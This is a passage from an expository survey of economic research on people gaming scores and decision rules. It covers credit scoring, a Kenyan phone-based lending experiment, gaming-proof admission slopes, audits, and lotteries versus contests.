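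Suppose that there are two features, the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of the card limit in use. (The second counts in reverse, so that a higher value is better.) Each has a natural level equal to the borrower's type plus an independent error as variable as the type itself. Nobody can game the history, but people differ a lot in how easily they can game card use, with a κ of 10. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives:

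| Rule | Weight on history | Weight on card use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| Bank sees both features | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.429 |
| Bank sees only the score | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.423 |
| Bank can commit | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.422 |

If nobody could game either feature, the naive weights would be right and the loss would be 0.333. Here, they are much worse than ignoring both features. Using the history alone gives a loss of 0.5, so even a feature that is easy to game can be worth some weight.

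If the bank saw both features under the third rule, it would want to change the weights to 0.41 and 0.17. The score overweights history and underweights card use. But the bank can't tell whether a given score comes from a long history or low card use, so it can't adjust the two weights separately. It can only scale the whole score up or down.

This limits what the intermediary can do. If it used the weights from the last row, the bank would notice that borrowers were on average better than their scores and would scale every score up by about 3.5%. Borrowers would then have more reason to game the score. To prevent this, the intermediary has to make the score right on average by overweighting some features to make up for underweighting others. This can't work with only one feature, because the bank can infer the feature from the score.

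In this example, hiding the details brings about nine tenths of the improvement that commitment would. That improvement is small, as in the one-score case without correlation. A bank that sees both features already gives card use so little weight that gaming does limited damage.

Ball also shows which features a score should discount most, compared with the weights a bank would choose if it could see the features itself. These are features that people vary widely in their ability to game, and whose natural levels are accurate signs of quality. Accuracy matters because an accurate feature gets a high weight, which attracts gaming. After the discount, the feature may still get more weight than a less accurate one, but by a smaller margin than the data would seem to justify.

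Banks can often buy a borrower's full credit report as well as the score, which would defeat the purpose of showing them only the score. Ball's model also has only one intermediary. He considers this reasonable for American credit scoring, where FICO had about 90% of the market, and leaves open whether any of the benefit would remain if intermediaries competed. A rival could presumably sell banks the features themselves, and each bank would want them.

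These results apply to rules that add up the features with fixed weights. If gaming ability varies enough, Ball can construct a different kind of rule that does better, but borrowers would have to hit one of two exact values, and he doesn't think such a rule is realistic.

### Weights when places are limited

In the scholarship model, the university can give each student any amount. If it instead has 200 places and admits the highest scorers, doubling the weight on its only test doesn't change who gets in, because the ranking stays the same. If it uses several features, it can still choose how much each counts relative to the others.

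*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) studies this choice for applicants who differ in both natural scores and gaming ability. Each year, applicants respond to the previous year's cut-off, and their response helps determine the next one. Under certain conditions the cut-off settles down, and the university wants the weights that work best after that. A high cut-off doesn't necessarily mean the weights are good, since it may be high only because everybody is gaming.

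To find good weights, the university can make small random changes to the formula and the cut-off for each applicant and see how applicants respond. It can then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that improves the outcome, without disrupting a whole year's admissions. Sahoo and Wager tested the method only in simulations, some using data from an American survey of school pupils.

### A field test in Kenya

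Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the idea on real people. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a "digital credit" app, which decides how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. Borrowers have a reason to game such an app. The researchers cite a 2015 news report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula and then took $30,000 in a day.

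They built a similar app with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Financial regulations kept them from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about them from their phone use. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants who used their phones like high earners. Others rewarded people for using their phones the way intelligent people do.

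The experiment had three steps:

- In control weeks nothing depended on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
- In other weeks it paid randomly chosen amounts for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change.
- In the last phase, it paid people according to either a standard prediction rule or a robust one that allowed for gaming. Some participants saw the formula and others didn't.

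The second step produced sensible estimates. Sending more texts was easier than making more calls, which was easier than receiving more calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as people at the 10th.

For income, the two rules paid these amounts for each call or text:

| Behaviour | Standard rule, in cents | Robust rule, in cents |
|---|---|---|
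| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters. The next table shows typical payment errors across all the characteristics the app guessed.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
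| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed, as the model forecast | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Formula disclosed, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Björkegren and colleagues found that when the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's. Compared with a secret standard rule, the error was 23% higher under a disclosed standard rule and 9.3% higher under a disclosed robust one.

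A lender that could keep its formula secret would still have done better with the standard rule ($3.78) than with a disclosed robust rule ($4.13). But participants had only a week for each challenge, and real borrowers can experiment for months, as the man with the SIM cards did. The authors also note that lenders and governments face demands to explain automated decisions, which is hard to do with a secret formula.

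The experiment compares a naive rule with one that allows for gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's example, that change reduces the loss from 1 to 0.29. The experiment doesn't test the much smaller difference between the fixed point and the best rule, so it strongly supports taking gaming into account but provides little evidence of how much commitment adds.

The rules also predicted people's characteristics poorly even without gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everybody the same amount would have been almost as accurate. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a formula than of whether lenders should use phone data.

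An early version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). The newer word, "robust", is more accurate, because the rule still rewards people for changing their behaviour and only limits the damage.

### When people respond imperfectly

The models assume that people know the rule and respond to it precisely, but participants in Kenya often didn't. When the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule penalised. Even when participants could see the formula and use a calculator in the app, about a quarter of the estimated changes did. Many of these estimates are imprecise, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to chance.

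The forecast for the standard rule was also far too pessimistic. It predicted an error of $7.78 when the formula was disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64, so the benefit of the robust rule was $0.51 instead of the predicted $3.76. People probably gamed less than the earlier weeks had suggested. A cap on payments may also have kept the errors down.

This weakens the case for a lower weight less than it might seem to. Frankel and Kartik point out that their formula, in which students add mβg points, can describe how people behave whether or not they calculate anything. The formula requires responses to be roughly proportional to the weight. The Kenyan data support this for rewards, though participants responded less to penalties. That is surprising if people care more about losses than about equal gains, as prospect theory holds. But avoiding a penalty meant doing less of something, such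 as making calls, and people who made few calls had few to cut.

The score should get more weight if everyone is slow to respond, because m is lower, but less if only some people understand the rule, because responses then vary more. Ball makes a similar point about secrecy, which may discourage gaming but may also leave people with different beliefs about the formula, making their scores harder to compare.

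A university that misjudges κ can still gain from caution. Suppose that it uses a weight of 0.59 because it believes κ is 1:

| True κ | Loss with a weight of 1 | Loss with a weight of 0.59 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The cautious weight does better than the naive one in every row. But if κ were below about 0.44, the naive weight would do better, so a university that cut the weight on a score that hardly anyone games would make worse decisions.

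Measuring how people respond before choosing a rule is expensive if it takes months of experiments. The online appendix to a later version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), considers a cheaper method: asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. Their answers implied that sending a text was about a hundred times as costly as the experiment indicated. Even so, the model predicts that when the formula is disclosed, a rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement in guessing income. For intelligence, it predicts no improvement. Björkegren and colleagues didn't try the survey-based rules on participants.

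## Should a rule remove every incentive to game?

Giving a score less weight reduces gaming, but in the scholarship model some gaming remains at any weight above zero. A gaming-proof rule would end it altogether. Perez-Richet and Skreta work out which rule of this kind selects best. If p(x) is the chance of a prize at a score of x, a rule is gaming-proof when, for any two scores x and x′,

p(x′) − p(x) ≤ cost of raising a score from x to x′

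The chance of a prize therefore has to climb gradually instead of jumping at a cut-off.

### Replacing the cut-off with a slope

Take again the 1,000 students with types spread evenly from 0 to 1, who compete for 200 places with c = 10. The chance of a place can rise by at most 0.1 for each hundredth of a point, so it must rise from 0 to 1 over a range of at least 0.1 points. The university does best to centre this range on 0.8, the cut-off it would use if nobody gamed. The chance then rises evenly from 0 at a score of 0.75 to 1 at 0.85. On average, half of the 100 students in this range get in, along with all 150 above it, which fills the 200 places.

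A student with a score of 0.78 has a 30% chance of a place. Raising the score to 0.85 would make the place certain. The student would gain 0.7 of the place's value but give up exactly as much to raise the score, so neither this student nor any other does better by gaming.

The slope does let in some of the wrong students. Someone a distance u above 0.8 misses out with a chance of 0.5 − 10u, and someone the same distance below gets in with the same chance. Each such swap lowers the winners' summed type by 2u. Per applicant, the loss is

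∫ 2u(0.5 − 10u) du, for u from 0 to 0.05, which is about 0.0004

This loss is tiny compared with the summed type of 0.18 per applicant under perfect selection. It lowers the average type of a winner from 0.9 to 0.898. The gamed cut-off of 0.9 selects perfectly, but students waste effort worth 50 places, or 0.05 of a place per applicant. The university would prefer the cut-off only if it valued one unit of type, the difference between the worst student and the best, more than 120 times as highly as a student values a place.

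Every student is at least as well off with the slope. A student at 0.85 used to spend half the value of a place on getting in and now gets in without spending anything. A student at 0.8 used to spend the full value and now has a 50% chance while spending nothing. A student at 0.77 used to have no chance and now has a 20% chance.

The slope has to be gentler when gaming is cheaper:

| Cost of gaming, c | Chance of a place | Average type of winners | Effort saved, in places |
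|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | from 0 at 0.75 to 1 at 0.85 | 0.898 | 50 |
| 5 | from 0 at 0.70 to 1 at 0.90 | 0.892 | 100 |
| 2.5 | from 0 at 0.60 to 1 at 1.00 | 0.867 | 150 |
| 1 | from 0 at 0.37 to 0.63 at 1.00 | 0.789 | 180 |

(The last column compares each slope with a cut-off on a test that has no maximum score.) At c = 1, even the best student in the country can't be sure of a place. As c approaches zero, the rule turns into a lottery in which everyone has a 20% chance.

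So far honesty has slightly reduced accuracy, but it can improve accuracy if only some students can game. Suppose that half have c = 5 and the other half can't game at all. The slope has to deter the half who can, so it still runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.0017 per applicant. The gamed cut-off lowers the average type of a winner from 0.9 to 0.875. Since a fifth of applicants win, its loss is larger, at 0.2 × 0.025, or 0.005 per applicant.

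Students who can game are equally well off under either rule. For example, a student with a type of 0.8 used to get in by spending half the value of a place and now has an even chance of getting in without spending anything. The whole gain, worth 50 places, goes to students with types between 0.7 and 0.9 who can't game, none of whom got in before.

### Small steps and long climbs

The even slope is best when every point is equally hard to gain. Otherwise, the best shape depends on whether people are more tempted to raise their scores by a little or by a lot.

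When each extra point costs more to gain than the last, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call decreasing returns, small increases in score are the hardest to deter. A rule that makes the smallest increase unprofitable also makes every larger one unprofitable, so the chance of a prize can rise no faster than the cost of gaining the first extra point. If the cost depends only on the size of the increase, the best rule again raises the chance of a prize in a straight line with the score.

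Removing every incentive to game can make a rule much less accurate. With quadratic costs, as in the scholarship model, the first small step of gaming costs almost nothing, so a gaming-proof rule has to ignore the score. With κ = 1, its loss would be 1, compared with 0.29 for the best weight. A small weight is always better than none, even when the loss includes what students spend on gaming, because as the weight rises from zero, accuracy improves in proportion to the weight, while spending grows only with its square.

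If each further point costs less than the last, there are increasing returns and the long climbs are the tempting ones. Suppose that a climb of x costs 2x/(0.1 + x). A climb of 0.05 then costs two thirds of a place, and one of 0.1 costs a whole place, as it did at c = 10. The best gaming-proof rule is now S-shaped:

| Score | Chance with a flat rate | Chance with increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
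| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.825 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The constraint binds between pairs of scores on opposite sides of 0.8. A student at 0.775 could gain two thirds of a place by climbing to 0.825, but climbing that far would use up the whole gain. Climbing only to 0.81 isn't worthwhile. The rule can therefore be steep near 0.8, where telling students apart matters most, and the loss falls from 0.0004 to 0.0003. A gamed cut-off would also waste about 61 places, up from 50.

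Perez-Richet and Skreta use the mathematics of transport to find these pairs in general. If a planner sets a different price for a good in each town, traders will move the good unless the gaps between prices are smaller than the cost of moving it. The chance of a prize at each score is like the price in each town, and gaming is like moving the good between towns.

Some gaming has a large fixed cost, such as the risk of a fine for any false address, however near. In an online appendix to their 2026 paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta show that, with increasing returns, the best rule can jump at the threshold by as much as the fixed cost. If the fixed cost were worth half a place, on top of the flat rate of 10, the university could let the chance rise from 0 at 0.775 to 0.25 at 0.8, jump there to 0.75, and rise to 1 at 0.825. The loss in accuracy would be an eighth of what it was without the fixed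 cost. If the fixed cost were as large as the prize, an ordinary cut-off would be gaming-proof.

### The most accurate test tolerates some gaming

When lying is free, whatever a rule can achieve when people lie, another rule can achieve when they tell the truth. This is the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design. But as Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) point out in *Score-based mechanisms*, it doesn't mean people should submit their natural scores when gaming is costly. The best rule may ask for gamed scores, because the cost of gaming can help separate the qualified from the unqualified.

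*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) looks for the most accurate test when gaming costs don't matter to the designer. Its main example is a regulator that tests cars' emissions, knowing that carmakers can install software to cheat. The regulator wants to approve every car that truly meets the standard and no others. The paper assumes that gaming has increasing returns or a flat rate, and that scores have a maximum.

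The same method applies to the professional body that wants to certify everyone with a type of 0.8 or more and has no limit on numbers. Suppose that scores can't go above 1:

| Cost of gaming, c | Score needed for the best chance | Chance for the qualified | Chance just below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At c = 10 the body raises its standard to 0.9, and qualified candidates below 0.9 make up the difference by gaming. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because it corrects a standard that the designer has deliberately set too high. At c = 4 the highest possible standard is no longer high enough. A candidate just below 0.8 could reach 1.0 at a cost of 0.8, so the body has to give that candidate a 20% chance of a certificate for not gaming. At c = 2 the body must also turn away a fifth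 of qualified candidates, or it would have to give too many certificates to very weak ones.

This accuracy leaves candidates much worse off. At c = 5, they get only half of what they would get if nobody gamed. Making gaming harder can also hurt them. As c rises from 2.5 to 5, unqualified candidates' chances fall, while qualified candidates still have to reach the top score and spend more on each point.

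In the later paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta compare this test with the best gaming-proof rule. The designer's payoff is the winners' total worth above the standard. The *price of honesty* is the share of that payoff lost by using the gaming-proof rule instead of this test, and the *value of honesty* is the percentage by which agents' total payoff rises. The table gives both for a population with evenly spread types, when the longest climb worth making equals the distance from the standard to the top score. The flat-rate row comes from the professional body at c = 5, and the other two come from the paper.

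| Cost of a climb of length x | Price of honesty | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 8.3% | 100% |
| Proportional to log(1 + x) | 6.25% | 144% |
| Proportional to x/(1 + x) | 4.4% | 209% |

Returns increase more strongly further down the table, and as they do, the loss from requiring honesty shrinks and the benefit grows. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this loss can be arbitrarily close to zero if returns increase strongly enough. They also prove that, with increasing returns, no agent at any score is worse off under the gaming-proof rule.

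The table uses the level of gaming costs at which the paper finds honesty's relative advantage largest, so the percentages would be less favorable to honesty at other levels. At c = 10 and a flat rate, the loss from honesty is 2.1% and the gain is 33%. That trade-off is still worthwhile, but only for a designer who cares about applicants.

### When honesty is the best policy

How much does the designer have to care? Suppose that the professional body gives a weight of a to candidates' own payoffs and a weight of b to the harm that gaming does to outsiders, such as the loss of trust after the liver scandal. With flat-rate costs, Perez-Richet and Skreta's condition for honesty to be optimal becomes

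c(a + b) ≥ 1

At c = 10 the two weights must add up to at least 0.1, and either one alone can be enough. If a is 0.1, for example, the body treats a certificate's benefit to its holder as making up for a shortfall of 0.1 in type, so it would want to certify anyone above 0.7. The best rule then has a slope centred on 0.7.

A rule that removes every incentive to game is also more likely to be optimal when gaming takes a lot of money or effort, and when the score is only weakly related to what the designer wants. If a higher score indicates only a slightly better candidate, giving some prizes to people with lower scores does little harm.

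The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If it fails, the best rule may involve some gaming, although a gaming-proof slope may still be better than a plain cut-off. The result also requires increasing returns or a flat rate. The quadratic scholarship model has neither, and it shows that a gaming-proof rule can then perform badly.

A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to know c. If the university builds its slope for c = 10 and the true value is 8, every student from 0.725 up will climb to 0.85, and 275 students will have earned a guaranteed place when there are only 200 places. Building the slope for c = 8 when the true value is 10 does almost no harm, raising the loss per applicant from 0.0004 to 0.0007. The university should therefore make the slope somewhat gentler than its best guess suggests.

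If students differ in how easily they can game, a rule that removes every incentive must deter the student who can game most easily, as Perez-Richet and Skreta explain in the online appendix. If a single student in the thousand had c = 1, the university would need the gentlest slope in the earlier table, and the average type of a winner would drop to 0.79. The university would do far better to keep the slope meant for c = 10 and lose one place to that student. This is a strong reason to choose a rule that deters most gaming rather than all of it.

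Perez-Richet and Skreta describe the effect that people who can game easily have on everyone else as an externality. When gaming is fairly hard to begin with, their presence helps people with low scores, who get a better chance under a gentler slope, and harms people with high scores. If those who game easily belong to an identifiable group, the designer can give that group its own slope. This has side effects when prizes are limited. In one example, gaming becomes harder for one of two equally large groups. The designer can then select better within that group and gives it more prizes, which leaves fewer for the other group unless a quota protects it.

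The slope also needs commitment, because once honest scores are in, the university would gain slightly by admitting exactly the best 200 students.

### Making gaming visible

Everything so far assumes that the designer sees only the final score. The 2022 paper also considers a regulator that can detect how much a carmaker has gamed, but can't commit to rejecting its cars for it. (If it could, it would simply do so, and nobody would game.)

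Such a regulator can add a middle grade to its test. Some clean cars get this grade instead of the top one, along with just enough dirty cars that a car with the middle grade is barely worth approving. If the carmaker games the results of even a few dirty cars, more of them get the middle grade, and cars with that grade are no longer worth approving. The regulator sees this and rejects them all, so the carmaker loses more approvals than it gained.

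In a simple version with only clean and dirty cars, the best test of this kind has a whole range of grades. It gives the regulator at least half the benefit of perfect information, even if gaming is free. A test with three grades achieves at least 80% of the best test's benefit. The method suits a firm that submits many cars and would be hurt if its own grades lost value. It seems less likely to work for a thousand separate students, because each has little effect on what a grade means.

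### What a limited number of checks can do

Another approach is to investigate some claims. Checks and penalties raise c and so allow a steeper slope, but the form of the penalty matters. Perez-Richet and Skreta give an example in which the chance of detection is proportional to the size of the lie, and the fine has a fixed part and a part that grows with the lie. When the lie is close to zero, only the fixed part affects how much one more point adds to the expected fine. Without a fixed part, tiny lies would carry almost no expected fine, and no gaming-proof rule could use the score at all.

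Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study which claims to check. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who have less than $2,000 in countable assets. Suppose an agency pays $100, $300 or $500 depending on need and charges a $1,000 fine to anyone it catches lying. If it checks 30% of claims for $500 and 10% of claims for $300, a false claim for either amount is worth $200 on average after fines. People entitled to $100 will lie, and everyone else will be honest. To make them honest too, the agency has to check slightly more than 40% of claims for $500 and slightly more than 20% of claims for $300.

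This pattern holds generally in Das and colleagues' model, where people with entitlements below some level lie and those above it don't. Since each check costs money, the agency may prefer to let the lowest group lie. Das and colleagues look for the policy that does best if people respond in the way worst for the agency, and they give a fast method for getting as close to it as one likes. Higher penalties or cheaper checks never make the agency worse off.

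The number of checks needed also depends on how the allocator divides the good. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) compares dividing a fixed sum in proportion to claims with giving everyone an equal amount up to what they claim. Suppose two people share 100. One claims 80, and the other has an honest claim of 40. Under proportional division, the second person gets 33 by claiming honestly and 50 by exaggerating to 80. Under equal awards, the honest claim brings 40 and the exaggerated one 50, so lying gains 10 instead of 17. In a model where each claim is either high or low, equal awards need the fewest checks on average to keep everybody honest.

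An organisation can check claims rarely if the same people apply repeatedly. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study an organisation such as a food bank that repeatedly gives something to one of several claimants. It can check the winner only afterwards and can't take the good back, so its only punishment is to treat a liar worse in later rounds. Their method gets close to the ideal allocation with a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a million rounds need about twice as many checks as a thousand. The guaranteed bound also grows with the cube of the number of claimants, so it is weak for large groups over short periods. The method doesn't help a university whose applicants apply only once, because there are no later rounds in which to punish a liar.

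### Merit plus a lottery

*Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2025) considers a single round with fewer checks than prizes. One application is allocating work permits to skilled immigrants. Applicants can claim anything without effort or expense, but a check reveals the truth, and anyone caught lying gets nothing.

If the allocator gave every prize to the applicants who made the highest claims, a weak applicant would get nothing by being honest but might get a prize by lying, because the allocator can't check every winner. Under the best rule, the allocator gives some of the prizes to the strongest applicants, checks as many of these winners as it can, and hands out the remaining prizes by lottery, so that weak applicants have enough chance of a prize to make honesty worthwhile.

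In an example with three applicants, two prizes and one check, types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with types above about 0.45 win if they are among the two highest. Those between 0.35 and 0.45 win only if they are the highest. Any leftover prizes go into the lottery. A weak, honest applicant has a 35% chance of a prize overall. One who falsely claims the highest type has a 65% chance of being checked, and so also wins 35% of the time. The winners' types add up to 1.223 on average, compared with 1.25 for a perfect selection and 1 for a pure lottery.

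The rule does less well for the university, where places are scarcer. With 1,000 applicants and 200 places, it works out roughly as follows:

| Checks | Students admitted on merit | Lottery chance for everyone else | Average type of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 111 | 10% | 0.72 |
| 150 | 158 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 200 | none | 0.90 |

With 100 checks, 89 places go to students whose average type is only 0.44. The slope for c = 10 did much better without any checks, because a bigger lie reduced a student's payoff more. Here lying itself doesn't reduce the payoff, so the weakest student is as tempted to claim the top score as someone who almost has it. The rule therefore has to give both the same chance.

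Checks also help only if they can establish the truth. An official can verify an address or a bank balance, but would find it much harder to verify how promising a research project is.

*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) extends the problem to applicants who arrive one at a time, as when a firm fills several identical jobs and must decide on each candidate immediately. While more jobs than checks remain, the firm can either hire the next candidate unchecked or check the candidate if the claim is high enough, and it does equally well either way. It will eventually have to fill some job without a check, and on average it loses nothing by doing so now. The firm can also choose between the two options at random, so random spot checks are optimal too. Once equal numbers of jobs and checks remain, the firm should hire only candidates whose high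 claims it has checked.

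## When is a lottery better than choosing the top scorers?

A lottery wastes no effort, but it also makes no use of any information the scores might contain. Economists first compared lotteries with contests in a setting where a score measures only effort, as when people queue overnight for tickets. In this setting, nobody starts with an advantage, and the prize goes to whoever is willing to give up the most for it.

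*Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) is motivated by computer networks, which often can't charge their users but can make them wait or solve pointless puzzles. Suppose two people want the same connection, and it is worth 10 to one and 6 to the other. In a contest, the first person has to put in effort worth 6 to outdo the second, which leaves a net benefit of 4. A coin toss takes no effort and produces a benefit of 8 on average. If the connection were worth 20 to the first person, the net benefit would be 14 with the contest and 13 with the coin toss. The contest is better only if one person values the connection more than three times as much as the other.

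### The hazard rate

With many applicants, each winner of a contest has to spend what the prize is worth to the best loser, and keeps only the excess of their own value over this. Winners of a lottery keep the full value, but on average they value the prize no more than anyone else. The comparison depends on the *hazard rate*:

h(v) = f(v) / (1 − F(v))

Here F(v) is the share of applicants who value the prize at less than v, and f(v) is the density of applicants at v. If the effort needed to win rises steadily, the hazard rate measures how quickly the people still competing drop out.

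The table shows results for 1,000 applicants and 200 prizes under two distributions of how much applicants value the prize. The first has a rising hazard rate, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second has a falling hazard rate and a long tail of people who want the prize very much. The share of applicants who value it at more than v is 1/(1 + v)².

| Values | Hazard rate | Best loser's value | Average winner's value in a contest | Kept per prize, contest | Kept per prize, lottery |
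|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1/(1 − v), rising | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Long tail | 2/(1 + v), falling | 1.24 | 3.47 | 2.24 | 1.00 |

Hartline and Roughgarden prove that a lottery is the best possible rule if the hazard rate rises throughout, and a contest is the best if it falls throughout. Their proof uses the inverse of the hazard rate, (1 − F(v))/f(v). Giving a better chance to people with a value of v also helps everyone with a higher value, because they could get the same chance with the same effort. The inverse hazard rate is the number of people with higher values who are helped for each person at v. When the hazard rate rises, this number is largest at low values, so the designer would like to favour the people who want the prize least. No rule can do that, because everyone else would imitate them, so the best option is to give everyone the same chance.

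If the hazard rate rises in some places and falls in others, the best rule combines a lottery with choosing the top scorers. The designer allows only certain levels of effort and draws lots among applicants who tie.

Chakravarty and Kaplan (2010), in *Optimal Allocation without Transfer Payments*, give research proposals as one example, and argue that few researchers would begin a project by writing a polished proposal if no grant were at stake. In their model, the best rule doesn't depend on how scarce the prizes are. Making effort proportionally less burdensome for everyone doesn't help, because people respond by making more effort. Condorelli (2012), in *What money canʼt buy*, allows for applicants who differ in ways the designer can see. If hazard rates are rising, the designer should rank applicants by how much they are expected to value the prize, and ignore their effort.

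These results don't apply directly to university admissions. They assume the prize should go to whoever is willing to make the most effort for it, but the student who would give up the most for a place may not be the best prepared. They also leave out head starts, which keep a test somewhat informative even when everyone games it.

### Weighing selection against effort

Li and Qiu include both. With gaming at a flat rate of c per point, their allocator maximises the expected value of

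α · (sum of the winners' types) + (1 − α) · (sum of all agents' payoffs)

where α is between 0 and 1. An agent's payoff is the chance of a prize minus the cost of gaming. Let Q(θ) be the chance of a prize for an agent of type θ, and U(θ) the expected payoff. For a rule that gives better types at least as good a chance, agents will go along with it exactly when three conditions hold:

1. U rises by between 0 and c for each extra point of type. If it rose faster, a weaker agent could gain by copying the score of a stronger one.
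2. U is never greater than Q, because the cost of gaming can't be negative.
3. Wherever U is less than Q, it rises by exactly c per point. An agent there is gaming, and someone one point better could get the same score for c less.

The allocator also can't hand out more prizes than it has. Li and Qiu show that the best rule divides types into ranges of three kinds. In a *no-tension* range, prizes go to the best agents and nobody games, because one more point raises the chance of a prize by less than c, the effort needed to gain that point. In an *efficient* range, prizes also go to the best agents, but they have to game to get them. In a *no-effort* range, the allocator randomises just enough to make gaming unprofitable, so the chance of a prize rises by exactly c per point.

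Their example has two agents, one prize and a c of 1. The share of agents with types below θ is θ², so high types are more common than low ones. If the higher score always wins, an agent of type θ also has a θ² chance of winning. The slope of that chance is 2θ, which exceeds c for types above 0.5, so those agents game.

In the example with α = 0.9, the no-tension range runs up to 0.34, the no-effort range from 0.34 to 0.79, and the efficient range above 0.79. When both agents are in the no-effort range, the allocator holds a lottery that gives the higher type better odds. Otherwise, the agent with the higher score wins.

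| Type | Chance, higher score wins | Payoff, higher score wins | Chance, best rule | Payoff, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The agent at 0.7 wins less often but is better off, because the burden of gaming used to outweigh the value of the lost chance. The agent at 0.9 wins exactly as often as before with less gaming, because weaker agents no longer inflate their scores.

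How much the allocator should randomise depends on α:

| Rule | Winner's average type | Spent on gaming by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 0.800 | 0.146 |
| Best rule for α = 0.9 | 0.798 | 0.104 |
| Best rule for α up to about 0.76 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.667 | 0 |

So even an allocator that cares three times as much about types as about payoffs should stop all gaming here. But it shouldn't do this by tossing a coin, because it can get the same saving and select much better.

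### Why half measures don't help

Li and Qiu prove that it is never best to randomise in a way that only partly reduces gaming within a range.

Agents of types 0.85 and 0.9 both game under the best rule for α = 0.9. If the allocator shifted a little of the chance of winning from the better agents to the weaker ones, nobody's payoff would change. This is because, by the third condition, U rises along a straight line for as long as agents are gaming, and the height of that line depends only on where it starts, at 0.34. Each group's gaming would rise or fall in line with its chance of winning, so total spending would stay the same, but weaker agents would win more often.

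The allocator can raise the line only by giving a better chance to agents who aren't gaming, because only their payoffs rise with their chances. So within any range, it should either randomise enough to stop gaming or not randomise at all.

### One prize and many applicants

As more agents compete for one prize, the no-tension range, where the highest score wins, expands until it covers almost every type. The best rule therefore increasingly resembles a winner-takes-all contest. This might mean that a large fellowship competition could simply pick the top scorer.

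Li and Qiu prove that the allocator's payoff from a winner-takes-all contest stays below the best possible payoff by at least a fixed proportion, however many agents there are. As the number of agents grows, the range of types that the contest and the optimal rule treat differently shrinks towards nothing, but the winner almost always comes from that range.

Suppose 1,000 students with types spread evenly from 0 to 1 compete for one fellowship, with c = 10. If the top scorer wins, the winner's type averages 0.999, but the students together spend about 84% of the fellowship's value on gaming. The alternative in Li and Qiu's proof gives the roughly 14 students with types above about 0.986 a chance of winning that rises with type, from almost zero to 14% for the very best. Nobody games under this alternative, and the winner's type averages 0.995.

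### Many prizes

When the number of prizes grows with the number of agents, as in university admissions, the best rule randomises around the cut-off. Types well below the cut-off get nothing, and types well above it get a prize without gaming. Some types just above the lottery range may be sure of a prize but have to game to get it.

In the university example with 200 places and c = 10, the best rule for any α up to about 0.95 is the gaming-proof slope from 0.75 to 0.85. At α = 0.98, when the university cares 49 times as much about types as about payoffs, it should randomise less. The chance of a place then rises from 0 at a score of 0.757 to 0.64 at 0.820, and a score of 0.857 guarantees one. Students between 0.820 and 0.857 game their way up to the guaranteed place. (These figures are for a very large number of students and places in the same proportion.)

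Li and Qiu compare the result to Director's law, the claim that public programmes mainly benefit the middle classes. In their result, the gains go to people near the cut-off and somewhat above it, because people far below it have no chance under either rule and those far above it never had to game.

All this assumes everyone has the same c. Li and Qiu leave open whether randomising is still best when agents differ in gaming ability.

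### Random classifiers

A similar result holds for an institution that can accept any number of people. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) let the institution announce a chance of acceptance for each score. They define a rule's efficiency as the share of correct decisions minus the average amount that qualified people spend on gaming, and they don't count what unqualified people spend.

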